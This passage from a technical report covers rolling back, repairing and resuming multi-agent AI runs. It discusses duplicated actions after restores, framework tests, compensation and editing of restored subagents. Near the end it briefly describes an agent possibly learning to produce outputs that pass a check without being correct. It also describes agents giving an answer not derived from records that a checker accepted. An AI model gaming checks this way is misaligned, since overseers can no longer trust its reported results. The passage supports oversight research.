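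However, these methods deal with outdated information, and A's file was wrong from the start. CoAgent would treat it as a valid change and pass it on to B. If someone noticed the fault while all three were still working, correcting A's file would trigger a notice to B, which could then repair its analysis. But CoAgent deletes an agent's undo data when that agent commits, so it helps less with faults found later. Lyu and colleagues also exclude a parent agent's subagents from CoAgent's guarantee, which covers agents working side by side on separate tasks.

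Checks before hand-over address A's mistake more directly. If the column comparison suggested earlier had been run at minute 38, A could have rolled back alone and lost 18 minutes. The later rollback loses 125 agent-minutes, so a one-minute check saves time overall even if it catches a fault like this only once in every hundred hand-overs.

A separate check is more reliable than a model's review of its own work. Wang compared several methods and found that asking a model to reflect within the same context reduced contamination by up to 45% in some models but increased it by 14% in Claude Sonnet 4. A separate check without access to the contaminated context reduced it by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Comparing outputs with trusted references from before the contamination reduced it by 50% to 100%. The client's original file would be such a reference, but not a copy that A had already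 cleaned, which could contain the same mistake.

Even the separate check typically left more than half of the contamination in place, so an overseer still needs checkpoints from before each hand-over. Saving A's state just before it released the file, and B's just before B read it, would also have preserved B's five minutes of good work.

### How much research covers this

In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting state, none of them from before 2025. The 27 include methods for reverting stored facts, compensating for half-finished workflows and undoing effects in the outside world. Probably fewer than 27 deal with any one of these. Because the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, it may be even rarer in the field as a whole.

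The survey describes rules for rollback across several agents as absent, and it found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. A small exception to the first finding is a 2025 system, discussed in the survey, that compensates for failed steps in multi-agent plans. The gap in measurements is also narrower than the survey suggests, because DART, AgentRewind and Crab all report how often recovery succeeded, although each was tested on single agents.

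ESR appeared in July 2026, a month after the survey, and does set out rules for removing a false belief from several agents. Its results come from one simulation, so it adds little to the measurements. None of these studies directly tested rolling back only the affected agents. A direct test would do this in runs with several subagents and real faults, then compare the finished work with that of a full restart.

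## Resuming without repeating or losing actions in the outside world

After the rollback in the hypothetical run, C is back at minute 45 and has no record of the email it sent at minute 75. The client still has that email, with its wrong figures. If nobody tells C about it, C will finish its task again and send a second report without mentioning the first, leaving the client with two conflicting reports and no explanation. If the client replied at minute 77, C also has a reply to an email it has no record of sending.

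The opposite error is also possible. If a restored record lists the email as sent when it never went out, C will skip it and the client won't receive it.

### The output commit problem

Rollback researchers call this the output commit problem. *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* gives the examples of a printed character and cash dispensed by a machine, neither of which the system can take back. The classical solution is to hold each output until the system can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. To make that possible, the system can save a checkpoint before each output or, usually with less overhead, log the events that led up to it.

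With a log, this adds very little overhead for an agent if crashes are the only concern. An overseer's rollback is harder to guard against, because the overseer may discard a state that the system could recover. Even if C's state at minute 75 had been safely stored, its email would still have been wrong. To guard against this kind of rollback, C would have to hold the email until nobody was likely to find a fault in anything the email relied on.

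In the hypothetical run, the detection delay was 45 minutes. If C had to send the client ten messages, each depending on the reply to the one before, holding every message for 45 minutes would add seven and a half hours. An agent can do other work while a finished report waits in an outbox, but it often can't continue without the answer to a question or the confirmation of a purchase.

The wait can be shorter if somebody uses it to check the message. The overseer noticed the fault five minutes after C sent the email. If the email had still been in an outbox the overseer could read, the overseer could have deleted it as part of the rollback.

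### Saving before or after the action

Choosing when to save a checkpoint cannot by itself prevent both repeated and lost actions. If C sends the email but crashes before saving a checkpoint that records it, C will send it again after resuming. If C first saves a checkpoint that lists the email as sent, then crashes before sending it, the client never gets it.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. They caused a failure between the action and the save, then resumed from the latest checkpoint using the framework's own recovery tools. They counted an error if the resumed run repeated an action or skipped one that had not yet happened.

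| Action | Workflows | Errors when acting first | Errors when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

The researchers placed every failure at the worst possible moment, so these numbers don't indicate how often real runs go wrong. They do show that neither order helps when a failure comes at that moment. Developers can shorten the gap but can't close it by reordering, because the email service and the checkpoint storage are separate systems.

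The order matters even less when an overseer rolls back a run, because the chosen checkpoint often predates both the action and the record of it. C's checkpoint from minute 45 would have no record of the email either way. A useful record of the email therefore has to be kept outside the state the rollback restores.

### Why the service does not notice the repeat

Many services can detect repeated requests. The caller attaches a unique reference to each request, and if the same reference arrives twice, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. This works for an ordinary program that stores the reference and reuses it when it retries. But a restored agent writes the whole request again, and because a model's output varies, the new request can have a different reference. The service would then treat it as a separate request and act a second time.

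In the *ACRFence* experiment described earlier, every restore led to a second payment. Zheng and colleagues also ran ten trials without a restore and got no duplicates, so the restore was the cause. Duplicates like these are hard to find later because each payment has its own reference and looks legitimate on its own.

Rollback can also restore an approval that has already been used. If an agent uses a single-use approval code and then returns to a checkpoint saved earlier, it has the code again and no record of having used it. In both trials where the service checked only that the code was genuine, it accepted the code a second time. When the service kept its own list of used codes, it rejected every reuse.

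Zheng and colleagues also looked for user reports of such problems in 12 agent frameworks and products, and found them for all 12. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool's action would happen only once. Some reports describe other kinds of damage. In the code editor Cursor, for example, rolling back to a checkpoint also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

### What five frameworks do when a run resumes

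Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, set out six properties that developers need to be able to rely on when a run resumes:

- Prefix continuation: The run continues from the last recorded state. It may replay earlier code to get there, as long as it takes the results of outside actions from the record.
- Effect exactly-once: However often the run stops and resumes, each outside action happens no more than once in each branch.
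- Fork determinism: If someone deliberately answers the same question differently in two branches, each branch follows its own answer.
- Checkpoint validity: The software refuses to save malformed data and reports an error.
- Consume-once: Only one resume can use an approval, and delivering the same approval again does nothing.
- Recovery determinism: Two recoveries from identical records make the same decisions about what to skip and what to repeat.

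Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict when the software receives the same approval twice. The software should ignore the second copy if it is an accidental repeat, but act on it if the user wants a second branch with the same answer. Khan proves that no software can always handle both cases correctly if the two messages are identical, because it can't tell them apart. The message therefore needs a marker that identifies it as a retry or a fork.

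Khan then tested five frameworks in the versions current in mid-July 2026. Most of the tests used simple programs instead of language models, so differences in model output couldn't affect the results. Khan counted the actions that really happened from a record kept outside the framework.

| Framework | Was completed work repeated? | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Not after a pause for approval, but yes after a crash | Ignored a changed answer; saved malformed data without an error |
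| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Only when the pause was in the middle of a step, as its documentation warns | Followed a changed answer |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Yes, with both recovery features tested | One feature left no sign of the repeat in the program's own state |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | No | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | No | Rejected damaged saved state with an error |

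How LangGraph handles changed answers is a particular problem for overseers. Suppose an overseer approves a payment, then returns to the checkpoint where the run paused and answers no. In Khan's tests, LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. It did the same in all 80 runs with live Claude models, where the tool carried out the original decision again.

CrewAI's repeat contradicted its documentation and was harder to see. In the test, one method finished, the next failed, and the restored program ran the first method again. The program's counter still ended at the right number because CrewAI had rebuilt it from its starting value. If the method had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the program's state looked correct. Khan tested CrewAI's Flows, which run methods written by a developer, but has yet to test whether CrewAI's teams of agents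 skip completed tasks as documented.

Some of these faults have lasted through many updates. By version 1.2.9, LangGraph had fixed two bugs that repeated completed work after a pause, but the problems with changed answers and malformed data appeared in all five versions tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. CrewAI's repeat appeared in every tested version that had the restore feature, up to late July. Later versions may behave differently, so developers should test the version they use. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removes the saving feature.

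### When several processes answer one approval

If a second copy of an approval arrives after a LangGraph run has finished, it correctly has no effect. But if several processes answer the same pending approval at about the same time, each can trigger the approved action. This might happen if a user clicks a button twice, or if a server gets no confirmation and passes the approval to another worker.

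With two processes, the action happened twice in each of Khan's ten trials. With 16 processes, it happened 16 times in each of ten trials, on both databases tested. Across 400 runs with different numbers of processes and different delays between them, the action happened 2,628 times instead of 400. LangGraph's saved state showed only one of the repeated actions, so an overseer who inspected it would have missed the rest.

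This happens because LangGraph doesn't permanently mark an approval as used until the approved step ends. A slower step therefore leaves more time for duplicates. In one test with a two-second step, all four processes got through even when their arrivals were spread over as much as a second. Agent steps often include a model call, which can take much longer.

Khan's own software, REMIT, has an optional fix. Before the step starts, each process tries to claim the approval in the shared database. Only one can succeed, and the others get an error. In the tests, including one with the processes on two separate machines, exactly one process went ahead with the step each time.

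With the repair on, an overseer who inspects a paused run uses up its approval unless they mark the request as an inspection, because LangGraph reads the run's state the same way for inspecting and resuming. Khan therefore left the repair off by default.

Developers could also switch to a durable execution engine, which skips recorded steps after a crash. One such engine, DBOS, passed every test Khan ran on it, including a fork with a changed answer, but it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval.

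### Keys and records that survive a rollback

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. An idempotency key is a unique reference that lets a service treat a repeated request as the same request.

For this to work after a rollback, software outside the model has to create the key and make sure the restored agent uses the same one. It could build the key from the names of the run, the task and the recipient, so that C's email gets the same key however C words it. The service also has to support keys and store them for as long as a rollback might reach back. Durable execution engines need these keys too. Khan notes that Temporal, a well-known engine, may carry out an outside action more than once and relies on the caller's key to prevent duplicates.

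A key can also block an action the overseer wants. C's corrected email belongs to the same task and goes to the same client, so under this scheme it would get the same key as the original. The service would return the old confirmation, and the correction would never go out. The overseer has to mark the correction as a new action.

Many services don't accept keys, so the software should also keep its own record of external actions. It makes an entry before each action, adds the service's reply afterward, and leaves the record unchanged during a rollback. When C returns to minute 45, the software can then show C the email it sent the client at minute 75.

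If an entry has no reply, the outcome is unknown, because the action may have succeeded before the reply was lost. Wang and colleagues recommend getting evidence from the service first, because a blind retry creates a duplicate if the first attempt worked. For an email, the software could check the sent folder. Mraz and colleagues add that services should confirm when an effect is permanent and visible. Many confirm only that they have accepted the request, which does not guarantee that it will succeed.

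The record can also help the overseer assess the damage from an error. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If the entry for C's email points to B's summary, and the summary points to A's file, an overseer who discovers that the file is wrong can find every email or payment that relied on it.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence that would use such a record. After a restore, a small model would compare each new request with the recorded ones. If a new request means the same thing as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without acting again. If an important detail such as the recipient has changed, it would block the request until the caller explicitly starts a new branch. They had not built ACRFence when they published the paper, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes.

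### Holding actions until the task is finished

Software can avoid many of these problems by holding an agent's outside actions until the whole task is finished and checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that puts the agent's file changes in a temporary copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end, the system checks them together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the applicable rules. It then either makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages, or discards both.

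Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, and uses the summary to draft a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they could leak the key. In 45 test workflows with risks of this kind, an unprotected agent broke the rules every time. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45.

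However, A's missing column breaks no rule about permissions or secrets, so Cordon's checks would probably have let C's email through. The hold would still have helped by giving a person time to read the email before it was sent.

Tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, but this figure excludes waiting for people to approve actions, which could easily be the longest delay. Holding actions also works only if the agent can finish the task without their results. If C needs the client's answer to continue, the message has to go out, and after that Cordon can only record it and help compensate for it.

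### Compensation

Compensation means taking a new action, such as refunding a payment, to counteract one that can't be erased. Khan traces the idea to *Sagas*, a 1987 database paper. A saga splits a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this approach to planning with several agents. It combines compensation with separate checks on the agents' output and management of the context they need. According to Guo and colleagues, it handles effects in remote services but not in local files or running programs. They also note that compensation needs a suitable way to undo each action, and that the software must keep the information this requires.

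Their own system, Planarian, collects this information automatically. It places a proxy, a program that all requests pass through, between the agent and the outside service, which is a database in the current prototype. When the agent sends a request to change some entries, the proxy saves the old values, makes the change, and records which entries it affected. The database treats these three steps as one unit, so either all of them happen or none do.

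During a rollback, the proxy undoes the changes in reverse order. Suppose an agent raises a price from 10 to 12 and later to 15. Undoing the later change returns the price to 12, and then undoing the earlier one returns it to 10. In the opposite order, the price would end up at 12.

This assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If a colleague had set the price to 20 in the meantime, the rollback would overwrite that with 10. Forked agents could interfere with each other in the same way, so Planarian doesn't let a fork use the proxy unless the service can create a separate branch of its data.

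Guo and colleagues replayed 50 database tasks, saving after every request and rolling back the files and database together. This took only 3% longer than running the tasks without saving. But Planarian rejects any request that it can't compensate for, so it would block all of C's emails, including the good ones.

The overseer can't fully compensate for C's email, but could write to the client at once to say that the figures are wrong. C needs to be told about both emails before it sends the corrected report, or the report will make no sense to the client. If the client has already made a decision based on the wrong figures, a correction may come too late.

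### Checking a restored branch before it continues

An overseer may want to keep work from more than one branch of a run, which makes it harder to work out which actions are still allowed. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, developed a checker for this problem. (Yusheng Zheng is also the lead author of *ACRFence*.)

In the paper's main example, an agent has to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase, and authorises a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L, planning to merge this new branch with the original one. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment. If the software relied on that workspace, it could ask the school for a second approval or pay L as well.

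The proposed solution is a record that links each step in the workflow to a particular action and that the agent can't change. The approval step in the restored branch is a copy of the original and has the same link, so the software reuses the existing approval instead of asking again. Paying L and paying R are separate actions, and the school's rules allow only one of them. Since the payment to R is already authorised, the software must not authorise one to L. The links come from the workflow, so they stay the same even if the model words a request differently the second time.

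Before allowing a fork, restore or merge, the checker lists every way the task could finish within the rules. It then removes any that could prevent a result the task still requires. Those left are all the safe ways to continue. If none are left, the checker rejects the change and supplies a proof that no safe way exists.

The checker would accept a fork between L and R before any payment, because the agent can still complete the purchase from either supplier. It rejects a workflow that has to keep open the options of a normal software release and an emergency one. A normal release needs approval before deployment, while an emergency release deploys first and files a report afterward. Each is allowed by itself, but deploying first makes a normal release impossible, and forbidding this makes an emergency release impossible.

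A decision also applies only to the record as it stood when it was made. If another agent acts while an overseer is preparing a restore, a change that was safe may have become unsafe, so the software has to check again just before making it.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts a change exactly when there is a safe way to carry it out. They verified the core of the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and also ran 19 tests. The proof rests on several assumptions:

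- Every tool call goes through trusted software, and the agent can't alter the record.
- The software knows the structure of the task, the results it requires and the rules that apply.
- The record correctly shows which steps refer to the same action.
- At any point, the number of possible calls is finite.

These conditions suit a purchasing system with fixed steps. They are harder to meet when an orchestrator creates subtasks as it goes, or when an agent can contact outside services through a shell. The checker also controls only which actions the agent may take. It can't verify the figures in an email or guarantee that an authorised payment succeeds.

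### Which actions an overseer can undo

The right precautions depend on what an overseer could do about an action after a rollback, which can change over time. An email is easy to withdraw while it is still in an outbox, but not once the client has read it. A payment is compensable only while the recipient can and will return the money. If an action's type is unclear, it is safer to assume the one that is harder to undo.

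| Type of action | Examples | Before acting | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible: the earlier state can return exactly | An email still in an outbox; a change to a database entry that only this run uses | Save the old value or hold the action | Restore the old value or delete the held action |
| Compensable: a new action can counteract the effect, but traces may remain | A refundable payment; a booking that allows cancellation; a new access key | Use an idempotency key if possible, record the effect and prepare the compensation | Check what happened, then compensate or keep the effect and tell the agent about it |
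| Irreversible: nothing can take the effect back | An email the client has read; a leaked secret; deleted data with no backup | Hold the action for checks and, if much is at stake, for human approval | Tell the agent what happened, prevent a repeat and limit the harm |

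## Editing the restored subagent and letting it continue

In the hypothetical run, A is back at minute 20 with the client's original data and no memory of the column it dropped. If the overseer resumes it unchanged, A reads the same instructions and files and may well drop the column again. *Get an agent back on track*, a guide for users of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, advises against prompts such as "try again" because they don't tell the agent what to change. It recommends restating the task after a restore, with the missing constraints and a way to check the result.

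### What an overseer can change

| Change | Example for A | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Keep every column in the client's file" | Guides the next steps, if A follows it |
| Plan | Add a step that compares the columns before A hands over its file | Changes what happens and in what order, possibly for several agents |
| Past message | Reword the orchestrator's original description of the cleaning | A reads the new wording as if it had always been there |
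| Tools and permissions | Make the client's original file read-only, or give A a tool that compares columns | Limits or extends what A can do, whatever it decides |
| Model | Continue with a more capable model | Changes how A interprets everything in its context |
| Note about the failed attempt | "An earlier attempt removed a column that the client needs" | Gives A information that the rollback erased |

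Adding a new instruction is the easiest change to make and trace, but it leaves any misleading text in place. Rewriting a past message removes that text. In Visual Studio Code, editing an earlier request also undoes the file changes made since then.

If the overseer rewords the orchestrator's message only in A's context, the orchestrator's context still contains the original, and the orchestrator may later judge A's work by it. The overseer should either change the message in both contexts or leave it unchanged and add a correction. The log should also keep the original wording, so that people can tell what A was responding to the first time.

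An overseer can change a plan by describing what is wrong with it or by editing its steps directly. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that offers both and shows the plan as a diagram of linked steps. Users can comment on the whole plan or a selected part, and can merge or split steps. In a user study, people combined the two approaches and had to balance effort, control and risk.

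Permissions are the only change in the table that doesn't rely on A's judgement, but they work best against actions that are always wrong. Making the original file read-only would protect the client's data, but it would not stop A from leaving a column out of its own cleaned copy. Banning edits to that copy would stop A from cleaning the data at all.

Changing the model may help if the task was too hard for the old one, though it blurs the effect of any other edit.

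### People editing messages

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets people try such edits on a team of agents. The researchers first interviewed five developers, who had to restart a run from the beginning to test each change. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message, so the user can return to any message, edit it and let the team continue. The earlier version of the run stays available for comparison.

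The saved states are approximate. For the web-browsing agent, for example, AGDebugger records the page address and the position on the page, but not the state of any program running in the page.

The researchers tested AGDebugger with 14 people at Microsoft, using two questions that the Magentic-One team consistently got wrong. The failed runs were 71 and 90 messages long. In the first part, six people spent 15 minutes looking for the errors in one run with AGDebugger and 15 minutes on the other run with a version that couldn't reset messages. They typically read for about ten minutes before making their first edit. Five of the six preferred the full version.

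In the second part, eight other people each received a list of the errors already found in one run and had 30 minutes to steer the team to the right answer. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but only two of the eight succeeded.

The participants made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Two participants succeeded, neither by making an instruction more specific. One told the team to use code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the work on a web page by having the browsing agent sort a table first. Both edited messages near the start of the run. Two successes are too few to show which edits work best, but later studies also found that late edits do little.

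Some edits failed because the participants didn't know how the agents worked. The browsing agent could carry out only one action per instruction, so a reasonable request to visit three websites didn't work. In other cases the agents seemed to ignore the edit, and one participant resorted to capital letters to tell them not to summarise a whole page. Because the agents' output varies even without edits, participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had any effect. AGDebugger also lets users change an agent's model and standing instructions, but no participant did, apparently for fear of breaking something.

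The study shows that developers like being able to go back and edit. It provides weaker evidence on how much editing improves results, since the second part had no comparison group and covered only two questions. Epperson and colleagues also note that 30 minutes may have been too short. Current agents probably follow edited instructions more reliably than agents did in early 2025.

### Automatic edits

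DoVer, the system Ma and colleagues developed, makes the edits automatically. It has four stages:

1. **Splitting the run:** A model divides the log into trials. Each trial starts with a plan and includes the steps that carry it out, up to the next change of plan.
2. **Proposing a fault:** For each trial, a model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
3. **Writing an edit:** A model writes a replacement for the orchestrator's plan or for one of its instructions to a subagent.
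4. **Testing the edit:** The software restores the state at the suspect step, inserts the replacement and lets the team continue. It does this three times for each edit.

The researchers count a proposed fault as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. They classify trials with clear but incomplete progress as partially validated and the rest as inconclusive, often because the agents didn't do what the edit asked.

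| Tasks | Trials edited | Reruns that succeeded | Inconclusive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported |

In one validated trial, the browsing agent had been scrolling aimlessly through a NASA picture archive. The edit was an instruction to search a particular week for certain words, and the agent team went on to find the answer. In a refuted trial, DoVer wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't find a file and told it to open one that was already open.

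Editing an agent's instructions may not help if it lacks the tools to follow them. In one inconclusive trial, DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down by only one screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. If an agent repeatedly fails to carry out a clear instruction, the overseer should check whether it has the tools it needs.

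Ma and colleagues also compared DoVer with two methods that act at the end of a run. In one, a model reviews the log and rewrites the final answer. In the other, the agents receive criticism and work for one more round. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failed runs in the mixed GAIA set. This supports going back to an earlier step, although DoVer had more chances to succeed, with about four trials per run and each trial rerun three times.

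DoVer also includes the correct answer to the task, which an overseer usually lacks, in its prompts for finding the fault and writing the edit. The editing prompt forbids the model from revealing the answer in the edit, but knowing it can still help the model choose which path to take. The success rates could therefore be lower in real work, where nobody knows the answer yet.

### Was it the edit or the second attempt?

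DoVer's results don't show how many runs would have succeeded if the software had restored them and changed nothing. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) included such unchanged runs for comparison in *MASIF*, their study of local errors that had not decided a run's outcome by themselves. They restored the state at each error and continued the run once with the original step and once with a corrected step. They used 50 failed and 50 successful runs for each combination of system and tasks. The table shows how often the failed runs then succeeded.

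| System and tasks | Resumed unchanged | Resumed with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The correction clearly helped in the first four rows, but the differences in the last three could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and many runs used a weaker model, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model doing one step of the work.

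The GSMPlus row casts doubt on DoVer's best result. DoVer repaired 49% of trials on the same type of system and problems, but 42% of the failed runs in that row succeeded without any edit. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of DoVer's success in mathematics may come from trying again. On GAIA, unchanged restarts rarely worked, so luck is a less likely explanation for DoVer's results there.

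Resuming can also make a successful run fail. When Huang and colleagues restored successful Magentic-One runs and changed nothing, only 36.7% succeeded again. This is another reason to leave unaffected subagents alone.

In a larger study of failed web tasks, a targeted edit did much better than repetition. For *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. Their software looks for signs of trouble such as a broken constraint, repeated steps without progress or an unresolved error. It then returns to that point and adds an instruction suited to the problem. If an agent keeps repeating itself, for example, the added instruction is to take an action that makes progress.

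One such edit repaired 20.15% of the failures. Up to three full reruns repaired 6.90%, and rerunning with the model's own reflections or a critic's advice did slightly worse. A single intervention at a random step, with no information about the problem, repaired 3.73%, and one at the last step repaired 1.31%. The targeted method chose both a better place and a better instruction, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

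*Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) introduces MARS, which searches through many possible repairs rather than trying a single edit. At each point, MARS can go back, add guidance or let the agents continue for a limited number of steps. A model scores the partial results, and MARS spends more effort on promising branches. With GPT-5.4-mini on GAIA, 106 of 165 runs initially failed. MARS repaired 40 of them and DoVer repaired 26. Adding a reflection at the latest checkpoint repaired only 13, which again suggests that late edits are less effective.

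An overseer can test whether a new instruction makes a difference by giving it to only half of the copies forked from A's checkpoint. According to Visual Studio Code, a forked conversation may share a folder with the original, so the overseer may have to set up separate files for each copy.

### An agent that rolls itself back

AgentRewind lets the agent itself decide whether to roll back. The agent has one tool that lists earlier checkpoints and another that returns to one of them. To use the second, it must write a note to its restored self about what it tried, what turned out to be wrong and what to do instead. The software restores both the context and the files to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. Notes from earlier rollbacks remain.

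Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that isn't met. The run ends when the agent meets them all or when five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

| Strategy | Success with GPT-5.4 | Success with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
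| Restart with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Go back to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantage over carrying on was larger on longer runs. The advantage over restarting is less certain because, with GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in success rates was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The two strategies also used different notes. Software assembled the restart notes from the checking program's output, whereas agents wrote their own when they went back.

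A second experiment used 50 runs in which carrying on had already failed. The researchers made two identical copies of each run, told both to work out what had gone wrong, and let only one go back to an earlier point. Going back rescued 30% of the runs, compared with 8% for carrying on. Using only runs in which carrying on had just failed somewhat favours going back.

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.4.

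| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

The versions without the note or without restored files did worse than never going back, which succeeded 62.2% of the time. Restoring the context but not the files creates the kind of mismatch described earlier, and without a note, the agent can easily repeat its mistake. Leaving the context as it is does less damage because the agent remembers what happened, though its old mistakes and conclusions can still mislead it.

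The agent chooses when to go back and writes its own note, and a program reports which requirement it has missed, so these results don't directly test an outside overseer. In the hypothetical run, no program reports to A that the client needs the column. An overseer may know things like this that the agent doesn't, but may also understand the agent's earlier work less well and would need time to read it. Each run had only one agent, so the experiment also didn't test consistency between agents. The tasks may favour rollback too, because Zhuang and colleagues built them around operations that ordinary tools can't undo, although every task can be solved without going back.

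### A note about the failure or a clean context

AgentRewind's results support adding a note, but other studies show that information about a failure can make the next attempt worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when they can see their own earlier errors. Showing the model fewer of its recent steps improved its performance on a task that didn't depend on older steps. Asking it to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect of earlier errors disappears when models reason at length before they answer, so it may matter less for newer models.

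*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes the problem mathematically. Let *p*₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds in a clean context, and *p*₁ the lower chance when a failed attempt is still in the context. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^*K* if every attempt starts clean
- 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1) if failed attempts stay in the context

In the paper's estimates for a set of programming tasks, *p*₀ is 76.1% and *p*₁ is 11.3%. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 98.6% of the time if each starts clean, compared with 81.2% if earlier failures remain in the context. But the first formula assumes that every clean attempt has the same independent chance of success. If A's instructions cause it to drop the column, cleaning the context doesn't remove the cause, and all three attempts may fail in the same way.

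*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found both problems in very small models. After a tool call failed, a model was more likely to write that exact call again. When it had four calls to choose from, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, and telling the model not to repeat it didn't help. Deleting the failure and trying again from a clean context led to even more repetition, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake.

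Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The largest model had 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models that run long tasks today, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to them. The point about clean contexts still applies to rollback, because restoring a checkpoint recreates the earlier context exactly.

A description helps only if it leads the agent to do something different. In a test reported in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried a puzzle about removing bolts. The original failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries with the history cleared, 16 of 18 with the full history, and 15 of 18 with a note the agent had written. In an earlier round, the researchers examined 24 such notes. In every note, the agent blamed the way it had carried out its plan or what it had been able to see. It recommended continuing with the failed plan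 in 15 notes and proposed a different plan in none.

How well a model uses a note also depends on its training. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a small coding model two attempts at each of 500 software repairs. After a failed attempt, they restored the files and showed the model its failed code and the test results. The original model did worse this way than with two independent attempts, and so did a version with ordinary further training. A version trained to recover from failures did better with the feedback. It repaired 52.8% of the problems within two attempts, compared with 36.3% for the original model under the same conditions.

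In a test with 20 attempts per condition, *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that clearing the context changed how coding runs failed but didn't make them succeed more often.

The evidence therefore favours removing the failed steps and adding a short, specific note. The overseer should write the note or at least check it, since the agent may have misunderstood why it failed. For A, the note could read: "An earlier attempt removed a column that the client needs. Keep every column, and compare your file with the original before you hand it over." This note gives A the missing requirement and a new step, without repeating the command that caused the damage.

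The note should also separate facts from guesses. If the overseer isn't sure why A dropped the column, stating a wrong guess as fact could lead A to make a different mistake. Visual Studio Code recommends recording useful error messages and decisions before a restore, since the restore removes them from the conversation.

### Counting retries

An overseer, or software working for one, could keep restoring A until its output passes a check. Suppose the check catches 90% of faulty outputs, and A's instructions make every attempt faulty. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 27% for three attempts. For ten attempts it is 65%, so the overseer would probably end up with an approved file that is missing a column.

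This assumes that the check has an independent 90% chance of catching each faulty output. If A makes the same mistake every time and the check is a fixed program, the check will either miss the first attempt or catch all ten. If A sees the results of the check, it may learn to produce files that pass without being correct, and the risk could be higher than 65%.

In an example from Luan and colleagues, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they couldn't get the necessary weather records. With two of the repair methods, the agents reported that the answer couldn't be determined. With a full rerun, they answered 30% but admitted that this was based on general historical patterns. The checking program accepted 30% because it matched the expected answer, even though the agents hadn't worked it out from the records.

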